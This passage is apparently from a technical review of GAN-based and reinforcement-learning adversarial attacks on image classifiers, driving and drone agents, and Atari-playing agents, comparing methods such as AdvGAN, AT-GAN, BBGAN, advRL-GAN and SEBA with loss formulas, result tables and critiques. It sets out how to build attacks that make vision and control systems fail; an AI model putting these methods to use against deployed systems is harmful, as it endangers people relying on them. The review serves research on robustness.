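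The paper's results on a public MNIST challenge come closer to that case. The challenge invited attacks on an adversarially trained network. Xiao and colleagues report that the network kept 88.93% accuracy on AdvGAN's images when the attacker had white-box access and 92.76% without it, which means AdvGAN caused errors on 11.07% and 7.24% of images. PGD, using the same attack loss with white-box access, caused errors on 6.21%. AdvGAN's black-box result was the best submitted at the time. AdvGAN was thus a strong attack by the standards of 2018, but the defended network still classified most of the images correctly.

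### Starting from the target model's features

Mangla and colleagues changed the generator's input. In AdvGAN++, the generator receives a random noise vector and the activations that the image produces in the target model's last convolutional layer. The researchers call these activations latent features, but they come from the target model and are not a generator's latent code. The generator outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation. Its loss combines a GAN term, the target model's probability for the correct class and the $\ell_2$ distance from the original image.

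The idea comes from earlier evidence that a network's inner layers are especially sensitive to adversarial changes. The features also summarize the image already, so the generator doesn't need its own encoder.

AdvGAN++ had slightly higher success rates than AdvGAN on undefended models: 98.4% on MNIST and 97.2% and 99.92% on CIFAR-10. Its advantage on defended versions of the same networks was larger, with rates of 20.0% to 43.2% compared with AdvGAN's 12.6% to 29.5%. (The paper's table swaps two of AdvGAN's defended rates for each network, but AdvGAN++ stays ahead when they are put right.)

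The features may not explain the improvement. Any wrong answer counts as a success in AdvGAN++, whereas Xiao and colleagues concentrated on targeted attacks, which are harder. AdvGAN++ also penalises the size of the change but lacks the cap on each pixel that Xiao and colleagues used. A fair test would give both generators the same goal and limit on the change.

The new input also means that an attacker who loses access to the target model can no longer use AdvGAN++ as designed. AdvGAN++ needs the target model's inner activations for every new example, while AdvGAN, once trained, needs only the image.

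### Shifting a generator that already works

AdvGAN and AdvGAN++ alter existing images. AT-GAN makes new images from random codes, as Song and colleagues' attack does, but without a search for each code. Wang and colleagues train AT-GAN in two stages.

The first step trains a class-conditional Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty and an auxiliary classifier. This gives an ordinary generator, $G_{\text{orig}}(z, y)$, which produces a sample of class $y$ from latent code $z$.

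In the second, they make a copy, $G_{\text{att}}$, and continue training only the copy. They drop the discriminator and minimise

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_z\left[-\log f(y_t \mid G_{\text{att}}(z,y))\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_z\left\|G_{\text{orig}}(z,y) + \rho - G_{\text{att}}(z,y)\right\|_2$$

The first term rewards images that the target model $f$ assigns to the target class $y_t$. The second term keeps each image close to the one the original generator makes from the same code and label, with a little random noise $\rho$ to loosen the match. This distance term preserves the realism learned in the first stage and makes it likely that the image still shows class $y$.

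These are the success rates against four versions of one MNIST network, model A. Three versions had adversarial training, one with single-step examples, one with examples from an ensemble of other networks, and one with iterative examples such as those from PGD.

| Attack | Undefended | Single-step | Ensemble | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.8% | 2.9% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 92.6% | 85.1% | 5.9% |
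| Song and colleagues | 82.0% | 70.5% | 75.0% | 84.6% |
| AT-GAN | 98.7% | 97.5% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

Iterative training cut PGD's success rate by 94 percentage points but AT-GAN's by only seven. Newly generated digits got past this defence, as they had got past the certified classifier. But PGD works under a strict pixel limit, while AT-GAN is only penalized for moving away from the original output, so the two success rates come from tasks that aren't equally difficult.

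The comparison with Song and colleagues' search is closer. AT-GAN did better on every MNIST network, but the results on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, were mixed. The search succeeded 96.7% of the time against the single-step version of model A on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 92.7% for AT-GAN. AT-GAN's clearest advantage over the search is therefore its speed.

Neither the loss nor the distance term measures what a person would see. If the original generator draws a bad 1, the shifted generator will too, and a large enough shift can turn one digit into another. Wang and colleagues mark some of the samples in their figures as unrealistic. The success rates could fall noticeably if people labelled the samples, as with Song and colleagues' supposed 1s.

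### When the discriminator is the target

Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, merged the discriminator with the model under attack. Their generator encodes a real image, changes its features and decodes the result. The discriminator $D$ is a ResNet-18 classifier with one output per class, and it learns from the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{ce}(D(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell_{ce}(D(G(x)), \tau)$$

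where $\ell_{ce}$ is cross-entropy and $\tau$ is the target class. The first half teaches $D$ to label real images correctly. The second teaches it to label generated images *wrongly*. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = 0.1\,\ell_{ce}(D(G(x)), \tau) + 0.9\,\|x - G(x)\|_1$$

Both networks are trained to lower the same attack term, so they cooperate instead of competing. For untargeted attacks, the method assigns each class a fixed incorrect class as its target. On MNIST, for example, a generated 3 should be classified as a 6 and a generated 4 as a 5.

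The targeted attack succeeded on 92.9% of MNIST images and 85.7% of CIFAR-10 images. But Shukla and Banerjee measured this on $D$, which had been trained to make those mistakes. $D$ could have learned to recognise some trace of the generator and give it the wrong label, much as a trojaned network responds to its trigger. We can therefore infer almost nothing from these success rates about how a separately trained classifier would respond.

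The joint training also made $D$ a worse classifier. It labelled 88.8% of clean MNIST images correctly in the targeted experiments, compared with 98.9% for a simpler baseline. On Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 breeds, the attack had its highest success rate, 98.9%, but $D$ labelled only 20.3% of the clean photographs correctly. Shukla and Banerjee suspect that the low accuracy caused the high success rate.

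Showing the finished images to an independent classifier would be a simple way to test whether the method finds real weaknesses.

### Learning which environments make an agent fail

A trained generator can also produce settings for a simulator. *SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2020) looks for conditions in which a vision system or a self-driving agent fails. Its method, BBGAN (black-box GAN), describes an environment by a short vector $\mu$, which might hold the camera's height, its angle and the weather. The simulator turns $\mu$ into images, as a generator does with a latent code, but it doesn't supply gradients.

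BBGAN therefore gets its training data by trial and error:

1. Draw many settings at random within allowed ranges.
2. Run the agent in each environment and record its score.
3. Keep the 100 settings with the lowest scores.
4. Train an ordinary GAN on those 100 vectors as if they were the real data.

The discriminator learns to tell generated settings from known failures, so training the generator to fool the discriminator also trains it to defeat the agent. The simulator and the allowed ranges keep the settings realistic. In an optional boosting step, Hamdi and colleagues add the GAN's outputs to the pool, select the worst 100 again and train another GAN.

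They tested three systems: the object detector YOLOv3 with eight settings, a driving agent with three, and a racing drone on tracks defined by three to five points. The table shows how often settings from each method caused a failure.

| Method | Detection, mean of 12 classes | Driving between two points | Drone, five-point tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 45.7% | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Gaussian process | 45.3% | 100% | 44.0% |
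| BBGAN | 74.5% | 98.0% | 86.0% |
| BBGAN with boosting | 80.5% | 100% | 92.0% |

The Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts the agent's score from the settings. It did as well as BBGAN on the driving task, which has only three settings, so a GAN is unnecessary there. The GAN helped more on the tasks with more settings.

Running the agent takes the most time. One driving episode takes about 15 minutes, so the 1,000 episodes used for the driving results would take 250 hours if run one after another.

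The failures are easy to interpret. The driving agent handled changes in weather but failed after slight changes in camera height or pitch, which matters when moving it to a different car. The drone failed on sharp turns and where gates stood close together. YOLOv3 often failed on objects seen from above and behind or above and in front. Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy car from angles BBGAN had found, and the detector gave the real photograph the same wrong label as the simulated one.

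### Can an image be both typical and misclassified?

A discriminator rewards images that are distributed like real ones, while the attack term rewards images that the target model gets wrong. If the target model is accurate, no generator can fully satisfy both objectives.

In the AT-GAN experiments, Model A misclassified 0.9% of real digits and 98.7% of those AT-GAN generated. If a discriminator knew each image's intended digit and labeled an image fake whenever Model A misclassified it, it would be right about 98.7% of the generated images and 99.1% of the real ones, even if every generated digit looked perfect to people. Because the target model's errors alone can distinguish most generated images from real ones, the loss weights in a GAN with an attack term determine how far the generator departs from the real distribution to cause errors.

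Wang and colleagues argue that AT-GAN's outputs can approach the distribution of real data. They claim to prove that if the shifted generator's images stay close enough to the original's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions goes to zero. The proof wrongly treats a small distance between images as a small difference between probability densities. The two parallel line segments used to explain the Wasserstein GAN are a counterexample, because the divergence between them is infinite until they coincide, however close they are. Closeness between paired images does bound the Wasserstein distance, but that is a weaker claim, since a slightly altered digit can be close to a real one and still almost never occur in real data.

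A discriminator doesn't always reduce attack success. When Xiao and colleagues removed AdvGAN's GAN term on MNIST, the success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1%. Also replacing the size term with a penalty on every perturbation, however small, lowered it to 86.2%. All three versions had the same generous pixel cap of 0.3, which may have given the generator room to fool both the classifier and the discriminator. They report only success rates for this comparison, so it doesn't show how much realism the discriminator added.

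Many later generators drop the discriminator and instead limit how much the pixels can change. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) compares the losses of five such attacks, including its own, and none has a GAN term. The older attacks raise the classification loss, and the newer ones push the activations of a middle layer away from their values on the clean image. Dropping the discriminator removes the conflict, but also any learned standard of what a realistic change looks like.

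### One pattern for every image

An attack loss doesn't reward variety. If a single pattern fools the target model on almost every photograph, a generator can reach a low loss by adding that pattern each time.

Nakka and Alahi found that the generators in two strong earlier attacks, LTP and BIA, add nearly the same circular texture to every image. They examined the layer that LTP attacks, which has 512 channels. The attack changed one channel a great deal, a handful moderately and about 424 barely at all. The most affected channels all responded to similar circular patterns.

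NAT trains a separate generator for each channel. It first trains all 512 for 15 minutes each, then fully trains the 40 whose perturbations transfer best. Different generators produced different patterns, and trying several on the same image raised the success rate. On seven transformer models, the best single generator changed the prediction for 25.0% of images. With ten generators, at least one succeeded on 44.9% of images, and with 40, on 53.5%. However, each generator still specializes in one kind of pattern, so the variety comes from having many of them.

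AT-GAN's distance term gives it some protection against this kind of collapse. The term penalizes differences between each output and the original generator's image for the same code, so producing one image for every code would incur a large penalty.

BBGAN trains on a narrower set of failures than its success rates suggest. In the detection task, about 37% of the 20,000 random settings per class caused a failure, or roughly 7,400 on average. The GAN learned from only the worst 100 of them (1.4%), so it could fool the detector every time and still miss most of the ways the detector fails. Hamdi and colleagues checked for collapse by plotting the generated settings and confirming that each one varied. This rules out a single repeated answer but can't show that the GAN covers the other failures.

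### Dependence on the model used in training

A trained generator learns the weaknesses of a particular model. When Wang and colleagues trained AT-GAN against the iteratively trained version of MNIST model C, its images fooled that model 90.0% of the time. AT-GAN images made against model A fooled that version of model C only 17.2% of the time. They fooled an undefended model C 65.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for PGD's images made against model A.

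How often a generator fools other networks also depends on their architecture. Nakka and Alahi trained NAT against VGG16, a convolutional network. One generator then fooled 16 other convolutional networks on 84.0% of images on average, compared with 25.0% for transformers.

The best recent comparison is *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 100 transfer attacks, including seven that train or use a generator. The attacks ran on 1,000 ImageNet-style images and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. The table gives results for the best of the seven, LTP, and for GE-AdvGAN, a descendant of AdvGAN that edits the gradients used in training. DRA has no generator and runs an ordinary iterative pixel attack on a specially fine-tuned substitute model. The averages cover eight standard models and five defences.

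| Attack | VGG-16 | Vision Transformer | Adversarially trained model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 52.2% |
| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.1% |
| DRA | 96.8% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 86.4% |

Trained generators remain very effective against undefended convolutional networks. Against the adversarially trained model, all seven scored between 38.4% and 45.7%, about the same as FGSM, which takes a single gradient step. These rates may overstate their success, because the benchmark counts every wrong answer, even when the model also gets the clean image wrong. DRA reached 70.8% against the same model within the same pixel limit, so transfer attacks can beat its defence.

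The pixel limit excludes generators that create new images, so these results don't show how well AT-GAN's approach would work against current models. The strongest evidence for the approach is still from 2019 and covers only images of digits, clothing and faces.

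## Training an attack agent together with a discriminator

BBGAN chooses a driving agent's or a drone's surroundings before the run begins. An attacker can also alter what the agent sees at every step of the run. Yu and Sun (2022), in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do this with advRL-GAN, which targets agents that play Atari games from the screen image. An attack agent learns to choose latent codes, a generator turns the codes into game screens, and a discriminator scores how real the screens look.

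### Why a game is harder to attack than a photograph

An attack on an image classifier is over once the classifier mislabels the photograph, but a game continues, and each perturbation can affect every later screen. Suppose an altered screen makes a target agent in Pong move its paddle up instead of down. Whether the agent loses a point depends on where the paddle is when the ball arrives, perhaps dozens of frames later, and by then the agent may have recovered. An attacker who treats every screen as a separate image can therefore cause many wrong moves without making the agent lose any points.

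A game also has no correct label for the attacker to push the target away from, since two different moves may be equally good. The attacker tries to lower the final score, but the game program that computes it returns no gradient. Even with full access to the target agent, the attacker could not backpropagate from the score to the screen.

Reinforcement learning can handle both difficulties because it works from rewards alone and adds them up over a whole episode. Yu and Sun describe the target agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP) with states, actions, a rule for how states change, a reward $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. The attack agent has its own MDP with the same states and rule, but its actions are latent codes and its reward is $-R$.

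Earlier black-box attacks on game-playing agents mostly trained a substitute agent in the same game, made adversarial screens for the substitute and relied on those screens transferring to the target. The attack agent learns from the target's own behaviour, so it needs no substitute.

### One time step

At time $t$ during training, advRL-GAN does the following:

1. Query the target agent on the clean screen $s_t$ and record its least preferred action $a_t^w$, the one with the lowest probability.
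2. Encode the screen with the attack agent's encoder $F_\phi$ and add a learned perturbation $\delta$, which gives the code $\tilde z_t = F_\phi(s_t) + \delta$.
3. Decode the code with the generator, which gives the adversarial screen $\tilde s_t = G_\theta(\tilde z_t)$.
4. Score the clean and adversarial screens with the discriminator $D_\omega$.
5. Show the adversarial screen to the target agent, which takes its most probable action.
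6. Play that action in the game, which returns a reward $r_t$ and the next clean screen $s_{t+1}$. Store $-r_t$ as the attack agent's reward.

The perturbation $\delta$ is a vector of trainable numbers that, as described, does not depend on the screen, so only the encoder can adapt the attack to a particular screen. An encoder whose last layer has a bias could learn the same shift without $\delta$. The encoder and generator start from random weights and learn the attack while learning to reproduce screens, so there is no separate, unattacked code from which to measure a latent distance.

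### Three objectives

The generation stage updates the generator's weights $\theta$, the encoder's weights $\phi$ and the perturbation $\delta$ at every time step. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(\tilde s_t)\right] + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$$

with $\lambda_1 = 10$, $\lambda_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_3 = 10$. The first term is the usual generator objective of a Wasserstein GAN and falls as the discriminator gives the adversarial screen a higher score. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is meant to push the target agent towards its least preferred action. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the perturbed codes and a standard Gaussian, and it plays the same part as the limits on code movement in the searches for single images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$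 is the $\ell_1$ distance between $\tilde s_t$ and $s_t$, which keeps the adversarial screen close to the clean one pixel by pixel.

The discrimination stage also runs at every time step and updates only the discriminator's weights $\omega$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(\tilde s_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[D_\omega(s_t)\right]$$

This is a Wasserstein critic's objective, which makes sense only if something limits how fast the critic's output can change with its input. Yu and Sun's algorithm has no step for weight clipping or a gradient penalty. The critic scores each screen separately, so it measures whether $\tilde s_t$ looks like a screen from the game, while $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$ measures whether it looks like the current screen.

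The attack stage runs once per episode and updates $\phi$ and $\delta$ by REINFORCE. It maximises the expected value of $-\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, with the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[-\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_{\phi,\delta} \log \pi(\tilde z_t \mid s_t)\right)\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the attack agent's policy. The generator gets nothing from this stage and learns about the target only through $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.

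This version of REINFORCE is especially noisy because it has no baseline and gives every code credit for the whole episode, including points the target won or lost before the attack agent chose that code. Discounting from the start of the episode also shrinks the weight of later points. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a common choice, a point at step 500 would count for less than 1% of a point at the start.

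### Scores in three games

The target agents were trained with A3C, a standard algorithm that runs many copies of the game in parallel. Yu and Sun trained advRL-GAN for 800,000 steps and compared it with six gradient-based or optimisation-based pixel attacks. Each pixel attack ran twice, once with white-box access to the target agent and once on a substitute agent with a different architecture, from which the adversarial screens had to transfer. C&W, the strongest of them in two games, searches for a small change that alters the agent's choice. These are the average scores of the attacked agents:

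| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Best transferred attack | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 44.40 (C&W) | 3.50 (C&W) |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | 19.50 (FGSM) | −22.00 (FGSM with a random start) |
| Chopper Command | 3,260 | 1,766.7 | 1,890 (C&W) | 250 (C&W) |

AdvRL-GAN did better than every transferred attack in all three games, but by a large margin only in Pong. There, the transferred attacks left the player near-perfect, with scores between 19.50 and 20.90, while advRL-GAN made it lose.

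White-box attacks were usually stronger than advRL-GAN. In Breakout, advRL-GAN beat five of the nine white-box settings, but it beat only one in Pong and none in Chopper Command, where even the weakest white-box attack brought the score down to 1,530.

AdvRL-GAN also changed the screens least. In units of 0.0001, its distances were 0.95 in Breakout, 1.55 in Pong and 18.15 in Chopper Command, and the smallest distances among the other attacks were 1.30, 4.67 and 23.77. The FGSM results show that these are averages per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, since changing pixels by 0.003 in Pong gave a distance of exactly 30 units.

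On an ordinary screen with 256 brightness levels, advRL-GAN's average change in Breakout is about a fortieth of one level. All the gradient attacks in Breakout and Pong also stayed below one level per pixel, so rounding the screen back to 256 levels would remove most of their changes. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the computer after the screen had been converted to decimals. AdvRL-GAN concentrates its changes in small areas, so some pixels may change by more than one level.

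The tiny limits also affect the comparison with transfer. They were large enough for white-box attacks to ruin the Pong agent's play, but an attack made on a substitute usually needs a larger change to work on another model. Yu and Sun did not test the transferred attacks with a limit of several brightness levels, a change people would still barely notice.

### How black-box is it?

Yu and Sun call advRL-GAN a black-box attack because it does not need the target agent's architecture or parameters. During training, however, it needs the agent's least preferred action on every clean screen. An attacker who watches the agent play sees only the action it takes, so advRL-GAN needs the equivalent of score-based access to a classifier. *Minimalistic Attacks* (2019) also defines black-box access to a policy as seeing its inputs and action probabilities, so the label fits an established definition.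 Needing this access still rules out the many cases where the attacker sees only the agent's decisions.

The agent's least preferred action may also not be the most damaging one. Training teaches an agent to choose good actions, and once the agent has almost stopped taking bad ones, further training does little to make it rank them accurately.

A more serious doubt concerns $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, which the paper prints as

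$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i} p_i \log \pi(s_t)\right]$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if action $i$ is the least preferred one and 0 otherwise. The logarithm is the same for every $i$, and the $p_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is simply $\log \pi(s_t)$. The least preferred action has dropped out of the formula that was supposed to promote it. Moreover, $\pi$ is the attack agent's policy, which outputs latent codes and assigns no probabilities to moves in the game.

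The surrounding text suggests that Yu and Sun meant $-\log \pi_T(a_t^w \mid \tilde s_t)$, where $\pi_T$ is the target agent's policy. This loss does fall as the target becomes more likely to take its least preferred action. But to reduce it by gradient descent, the attacker has to backpropagate through the target agent, which requires white-box access. A substitute agent or many extra queries could provide an approximate gradient, but Yu and Sun say their method needs no substitute, and their algorithm includes no such queries. The term did help in practice, since removing it weakened the attack in all six games of the ablation. Without knowing how they computed its gradient, we can't be sure that the Pong result came from black-box access alone.

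The description of the policy has a smaller gap. REINFORCE and the Kullback–Leibler term both need a probability distribution over codes, but an encoder output plus a fixed vector is a single code. The attack agent presumably samples from a Gaussian around that code, but the paper does not give the spread.

### How reliable are the scores?

The paper reports averages over ten trials, with no intervals or standard deviations in the main text. Its tables suggest that chance had a large effect. In Breakout, transferred FGSM with a limit of 0.0003 left the target with 142.40 points. An attack with the same limit left it with 62.10, even though it perturbed only frames where the target strongly preferred its best action to its worst, and perturbing every frame should do at least as much damage. In Chopper Command, doubling the limit of one transferred attack raised the target's score from 2,350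 to 2,930. If chance can produce differences of that size, it may also account for advRL-GAN's lead of 6 points in Breakout and 123 in Chopper Command. Its lead of more than 31 points in Pong is much harder to attribute to chance.

Two entries look wrong for other reasons. One is the white-box score of −22 in Pong. In a later Pong experiment by Huang, Jin and colleagues, the unattacked agent scored 21 in all ten runs and the most heavily attacked agent scored −21 in all ten, which suggests that these are the limits of the game. If so, −22 is impossible and is probably a mistake for −21 or a slightly higher score. The same table lists −21 for plain FGSM, so the correction would hardly change the comparison.

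The other is advRL-GAN's 1,766.7 in Chopper Command. Almost all the other scores in that table are multiples of ten, as expected for averages of ten games scored in hundreds. Ten such games cannot average 1,766.7, but 30 games totalling 53,000 points would. advRL-GAN's other two scores, 38.23 and −12.07, also fit averages over 30 games and cannot be averages of ten whole numbers. A "trial" may therefore have consisted of three games. But two scores for a rival attack, 2,714.3 and 2,337.5, fit averages over seven and eight games, so the number of games probably varied from row to row.

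The experiments also lack a control for the generator's own errors. During an attack, the target agent receives only a decoded copy of the real screen, and small errors in that copy could lower its score even without an adversarial change. Running the target agent on screens from an encoder and generator trained only for reconstruction would show how much of the drop comes from these errors. This control matters most in Chopper Command, where the decoded screens differed from the originals 19 times as much as in Breakout.

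Yu and Sun describe the adversarial screens as "semantically more natural" than those of other attacks, and support this with pictures of the changes. AdvRL-GAN altered the areas around the paddle and ball in Breakout, the right-hand paddle in Pong and a truck in Chopper Command, while FGSM altered the whole screen. The pictures are good evidence that the changes are concentrated in places that matter to the game, but they don't show how natural the screens look, and the main text reports no human study. Yu and Sun also say that the clean and adversarial screens look the same to people. AdvRL-GAN therefore uses its latent space to find a small, well-placed perturbation rather than a visibly new but realistic screen that the target handles badly.

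### SEBA replaces the missing gradient

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trains a generator and discriminator for the same purpose but drops the attack agent, because an agent that learns by trial and error would need a huge amount of experience to choose a change for every pixel value. A colour screen of 84 by 84 pixels has 21,168 such values. AdvRL-GAN deals with this problem by letting the agent choose a latent code. SEBA's generator outputs a pixel perturbation directly, as AdvGAN's does, and learns from a gradient instead of by trial and error.

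The gradient comes from a network $Q$ that predicts how many points the target agent will score from now on, given the perturbed screen $s'$ and the action $a$ that the target takes. Huang and colleagues call $Q$ a shadow critic. This is the reinforcement-learning sense of the word, a predictor of future reward, and has nothing to do with the critic of a Wasserstein GAN. The shadow critic learns by making its prediction at one step agree with the reward received plus its discounted prediction for the next step:

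$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s'_t, a_t) - r_t - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[Q(s'_{t+1}, a)\right]\right)^2\right]$$

The generator then minimises the average of $-\log D(s') + \lambda\, Q(s', a)$, with $\lambda = 1$. The first term is low when the discriminator classifies the screen as clean, and the second is low when the shadow critic predicts a low score. Unlike the game, the shadow critic is a neural network that the attacker owns, so the attacker can differentiate it.

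Training alternates between the shadow critic and the generator and discriminator. The shadow critic first learns from the target's behaviour under attack for 5,000 steps, while the generator and discriminator stay fixed. The generator and discriminator then train for 5,000 steps with the shadow critic fixed. This cycle runs 20 times.

It is not obvious why this gradient should work. A perturbation can hurt the target only by changing its action, because altering the screen doesn't alter the game's state. But the attacker can't differentiate through the target's choice of action, so the gradient passes through $s'$ and treats $a$ as fixed. A possible explanation is that the shadow critic learns to predict the target's action from the screen alone, since the action depends on the screen. Its gradient would then point towards screens that lead to bad actions.

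SEBA also learns a world model, a network that predicts the next screen and reward from past screens and actions. For each real step of the game, the world model generates four imagined ones. This cut the number of real steps in the simulated robot tasks from 800,000 to 160,000 without making the attack clearly weaker. The number of queries to the target agent stayed at 800,000, because the agent still had to choose actions on the imagined screens.

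Huang and colleagues tested SEBA on five simulated robot tasks with continuous actions, such as joint movements, and on three Atari games. No attack could change a pixel by more than 8/255. The table gives the target agent's average score in three of the robot tasks and all three games. OPTIMAL is an earlier black-box attack that uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose the perturbation.

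| Task | No attack | SEBA | OPTIMAL | Best white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 1.6 | 271.7 | 29.0 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 35.7 | 631.3 | 149.6 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 0.3 | 592.6 | 26.2 |
| Freeway | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| Pong | 21 | 3 | 18 | −21 |
| Alien | 8,858 | 982 | 7,400 | 443 |

SEBA beat the white-box attacks on the robot tasks, although it had less information about the target. Some of those attacks, such as PGD, have good gradients but work on one frame at a time, whereas SEBA's shadow critic estimates the effect on the rest of the run. In a fifth task, where a one-legged robot must stay upright, the target scored 1.9 under PGD and 1.3 under SEBA. Planning ahead probably gains little there because a fall may be hard to recover from. In the Atari games, SEBA was weaker than PA-AD, a white-box attack that also trains part of the attack by reinforcement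 learning.

Huang and colleagues' ablation separates the effects of the components better than advRL-GAN's does. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that an image network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. Removing the discriminator raised the FID from 62.4 to 97.2 but barely affected the scores, and in Walker Walk the attack became stronger. Training the shadow critic on clean screens instead of perturbed ones weakened the attack most, raising the Walker Walk score from 35.7 to 118.1. The discriminator therefore made the images more realistic and the shadow critic made the attack more effective, at least when a strict pixel limit already kept the changes small.

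SEBA can also target a particular action. In Walker Walk, the generator learned to keep one of the robot's movements between −0.6 and −0.4, on a scale from −1 to 1. It succeeded in 91.3% of steps, compared with 37.2% for PGD. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the movement falls in that range without an attack, so it is unclear how much the perturbation contributed.

The SEBA experiments did not include advRL-GAN, and the two methods' Pong scores are not comparable because Yu and Sun's target seems to have been far easier to fool. AdvRL-GAN brought that target down to −12, while SEBA brought its own down to 3 with much larger changes to the screen. But white-box FGSM brought Yu and Sun's target down to −20.7 with a limit of 0.001 per pixel, while two of the white-box attacks in the SEBA experiments left their target at 14 and 15 with a limit about 31 times as large. SEBA needed less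 experience on Atari, using 80,000 game steps and 400,000 queries to the target. AdvRL-GAN's 800,000 steps would take 1.6 million queries, because each step requires one on the clean screen and one on the adversarial screen.

OPTIMAL is also relevant to Yu and Sun's claim that advRL-GAN is the first attack on a deep reinforcement-learning agent to use reinforcement learning. OPTIMAL, from 2021, defines the attacker's reward as the negative of the target's score, exactly as advRL-GAN does. Yu and Sun cite OPTIMAL, but as a way of training robust policies. The new part of advRL-GAN seems to be its use of latent codes as the attack agent's actions.

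### An agent that edits pixels

An attack agent can also be useful against a target that doesn't make sequential decisions. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) trains one against image classifiers. Each episode starts with a new image. At each step, the agent sees the current image, its true label and the target model's class probabilities, then picks five pixel values and changes each by up to 0.05. The episode ends when the classifier errs or the agent runs out of steps. The steps only build up one perturbation, and the training is meant to make the agent better at attacking images it has not seen.

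Domico and colleagues point out that earlier reinforcement-learning attacks treated every input as a separate problem. Work on such attacks continues with *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026), which also formulates the search for a perturbation as an MDP. The attack uses only the target model's class scores and is designed to make as few queries as possible.

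Domico and colleagues give their agent one of two goals. Under the first, called RL Max Loss, the reward for a step is the drop in the log probability of the true label:

$$r_t = \log Z_y(x_t) - \log Z_y(x_{t+1})$$

where $Z_y(x)$ is the target model's probability for the true label $y$. The rewards over an episode add up to the total drop, however the agent gets there, and discounting makes a quick drop worth more. The whole perturbation has to stay within an $\ell_2$ length of 0.3. The second goal, RL Min Norm, has no such limit and instead takes any growth in the perturbation's length off the reward. In both versions, the attack keeps a change only if it helps towards the goal and otherwise restores the previous image.

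Because of this rule, even an untrained agent does a workable random search, and training only has to improve on it. Training raised the success rate by up to 13.2% and cut the average number of queries in successful attacks by up to 16.9%. The trained agents did about as well on new images as on their training images, which is good evidence that they had learned something general about the target model.

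The comparison with Square, an established black-box attack that changes random square blocks, is closer than the paper's summary suggests. Domico and colleagues report up to 17% more success with 31% fewer queries, but these figures come from one test, on SVHN house numbers with the classifier VGG-16. In that test, RL Min Norm succeeded on 65% of images and Square on 48%, but RL Min Norm's perturbations had an average length of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for Square. RL Max Loss, at the same length as Square, succeeded on 60%. Across all six combinations of dataset and classifier, RL Max Loss beat Square in four and lost in two. Its 12-point lead on SVHN with VGG-16 was the largest difference, and the other five were between 3 and 6 percentage points. The query counts also exclude queries made during training, so the agent saves queries overall only if the attacker has many images to attack.

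Domico and colleagues' agent has no discriminator and relies only on the length of the perturbation to keep its images realistic. It changes just five of an image's 3,072 values at a time, because choosing a change for every pixel would make learning too hard. They suggest letting the agent make its changes in a latent space instead, but did not test this.

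## How the reward affects realism and attack success

Domico and colleagues' agent has no discriminator, but one of its two goals subtracts any growth in the perturbation from the reward as a proxy for realism. AdvRL-GAN keeps realism out of the reward. Its attack agent earns only the negative of the game score, while separate losses push the screens towards looking real. The difference matters because reinforcement learning trains the agent to increase its reward, and any quality omitted from the reward can get worse without reducing it.

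### Inside or outside the reward

Negating the target's reward $R$ reverses the ranking of outcomes, so the target's best episode becomes the attacker's worst. The new reward, $-R$, puts no value on how the screens look. An attacker can add realism to it:

$$\tilde r_t = -R_t + w\,D(\tilde s_t)$$

Here $D(\tilde s_t)$ is the discriminator's score for the altered screen at step $t$, and $w$ is its weight. The agent needs only this score, not the discriminator's gradient. Because it maximises the total reward over the episode, it may show one poor screen if that leads to many good ones, or steer the game towards situations the generator draws well.

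*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer episodes, which matters for a per-step realism bonus in games that can end early. Suppose an attack agent in Breakout receives a realism score of 0.8 at each step, with a weight of 0.1. Before discounting, 500 extra steps would add 40 to its reward, enough to offset letting the target score 40 more points. The bonus would then reward the agent for keeping the target alive. If the discriminator's scores lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from each turns the bonus into a penalty, which favours short games and so fits the attack better.

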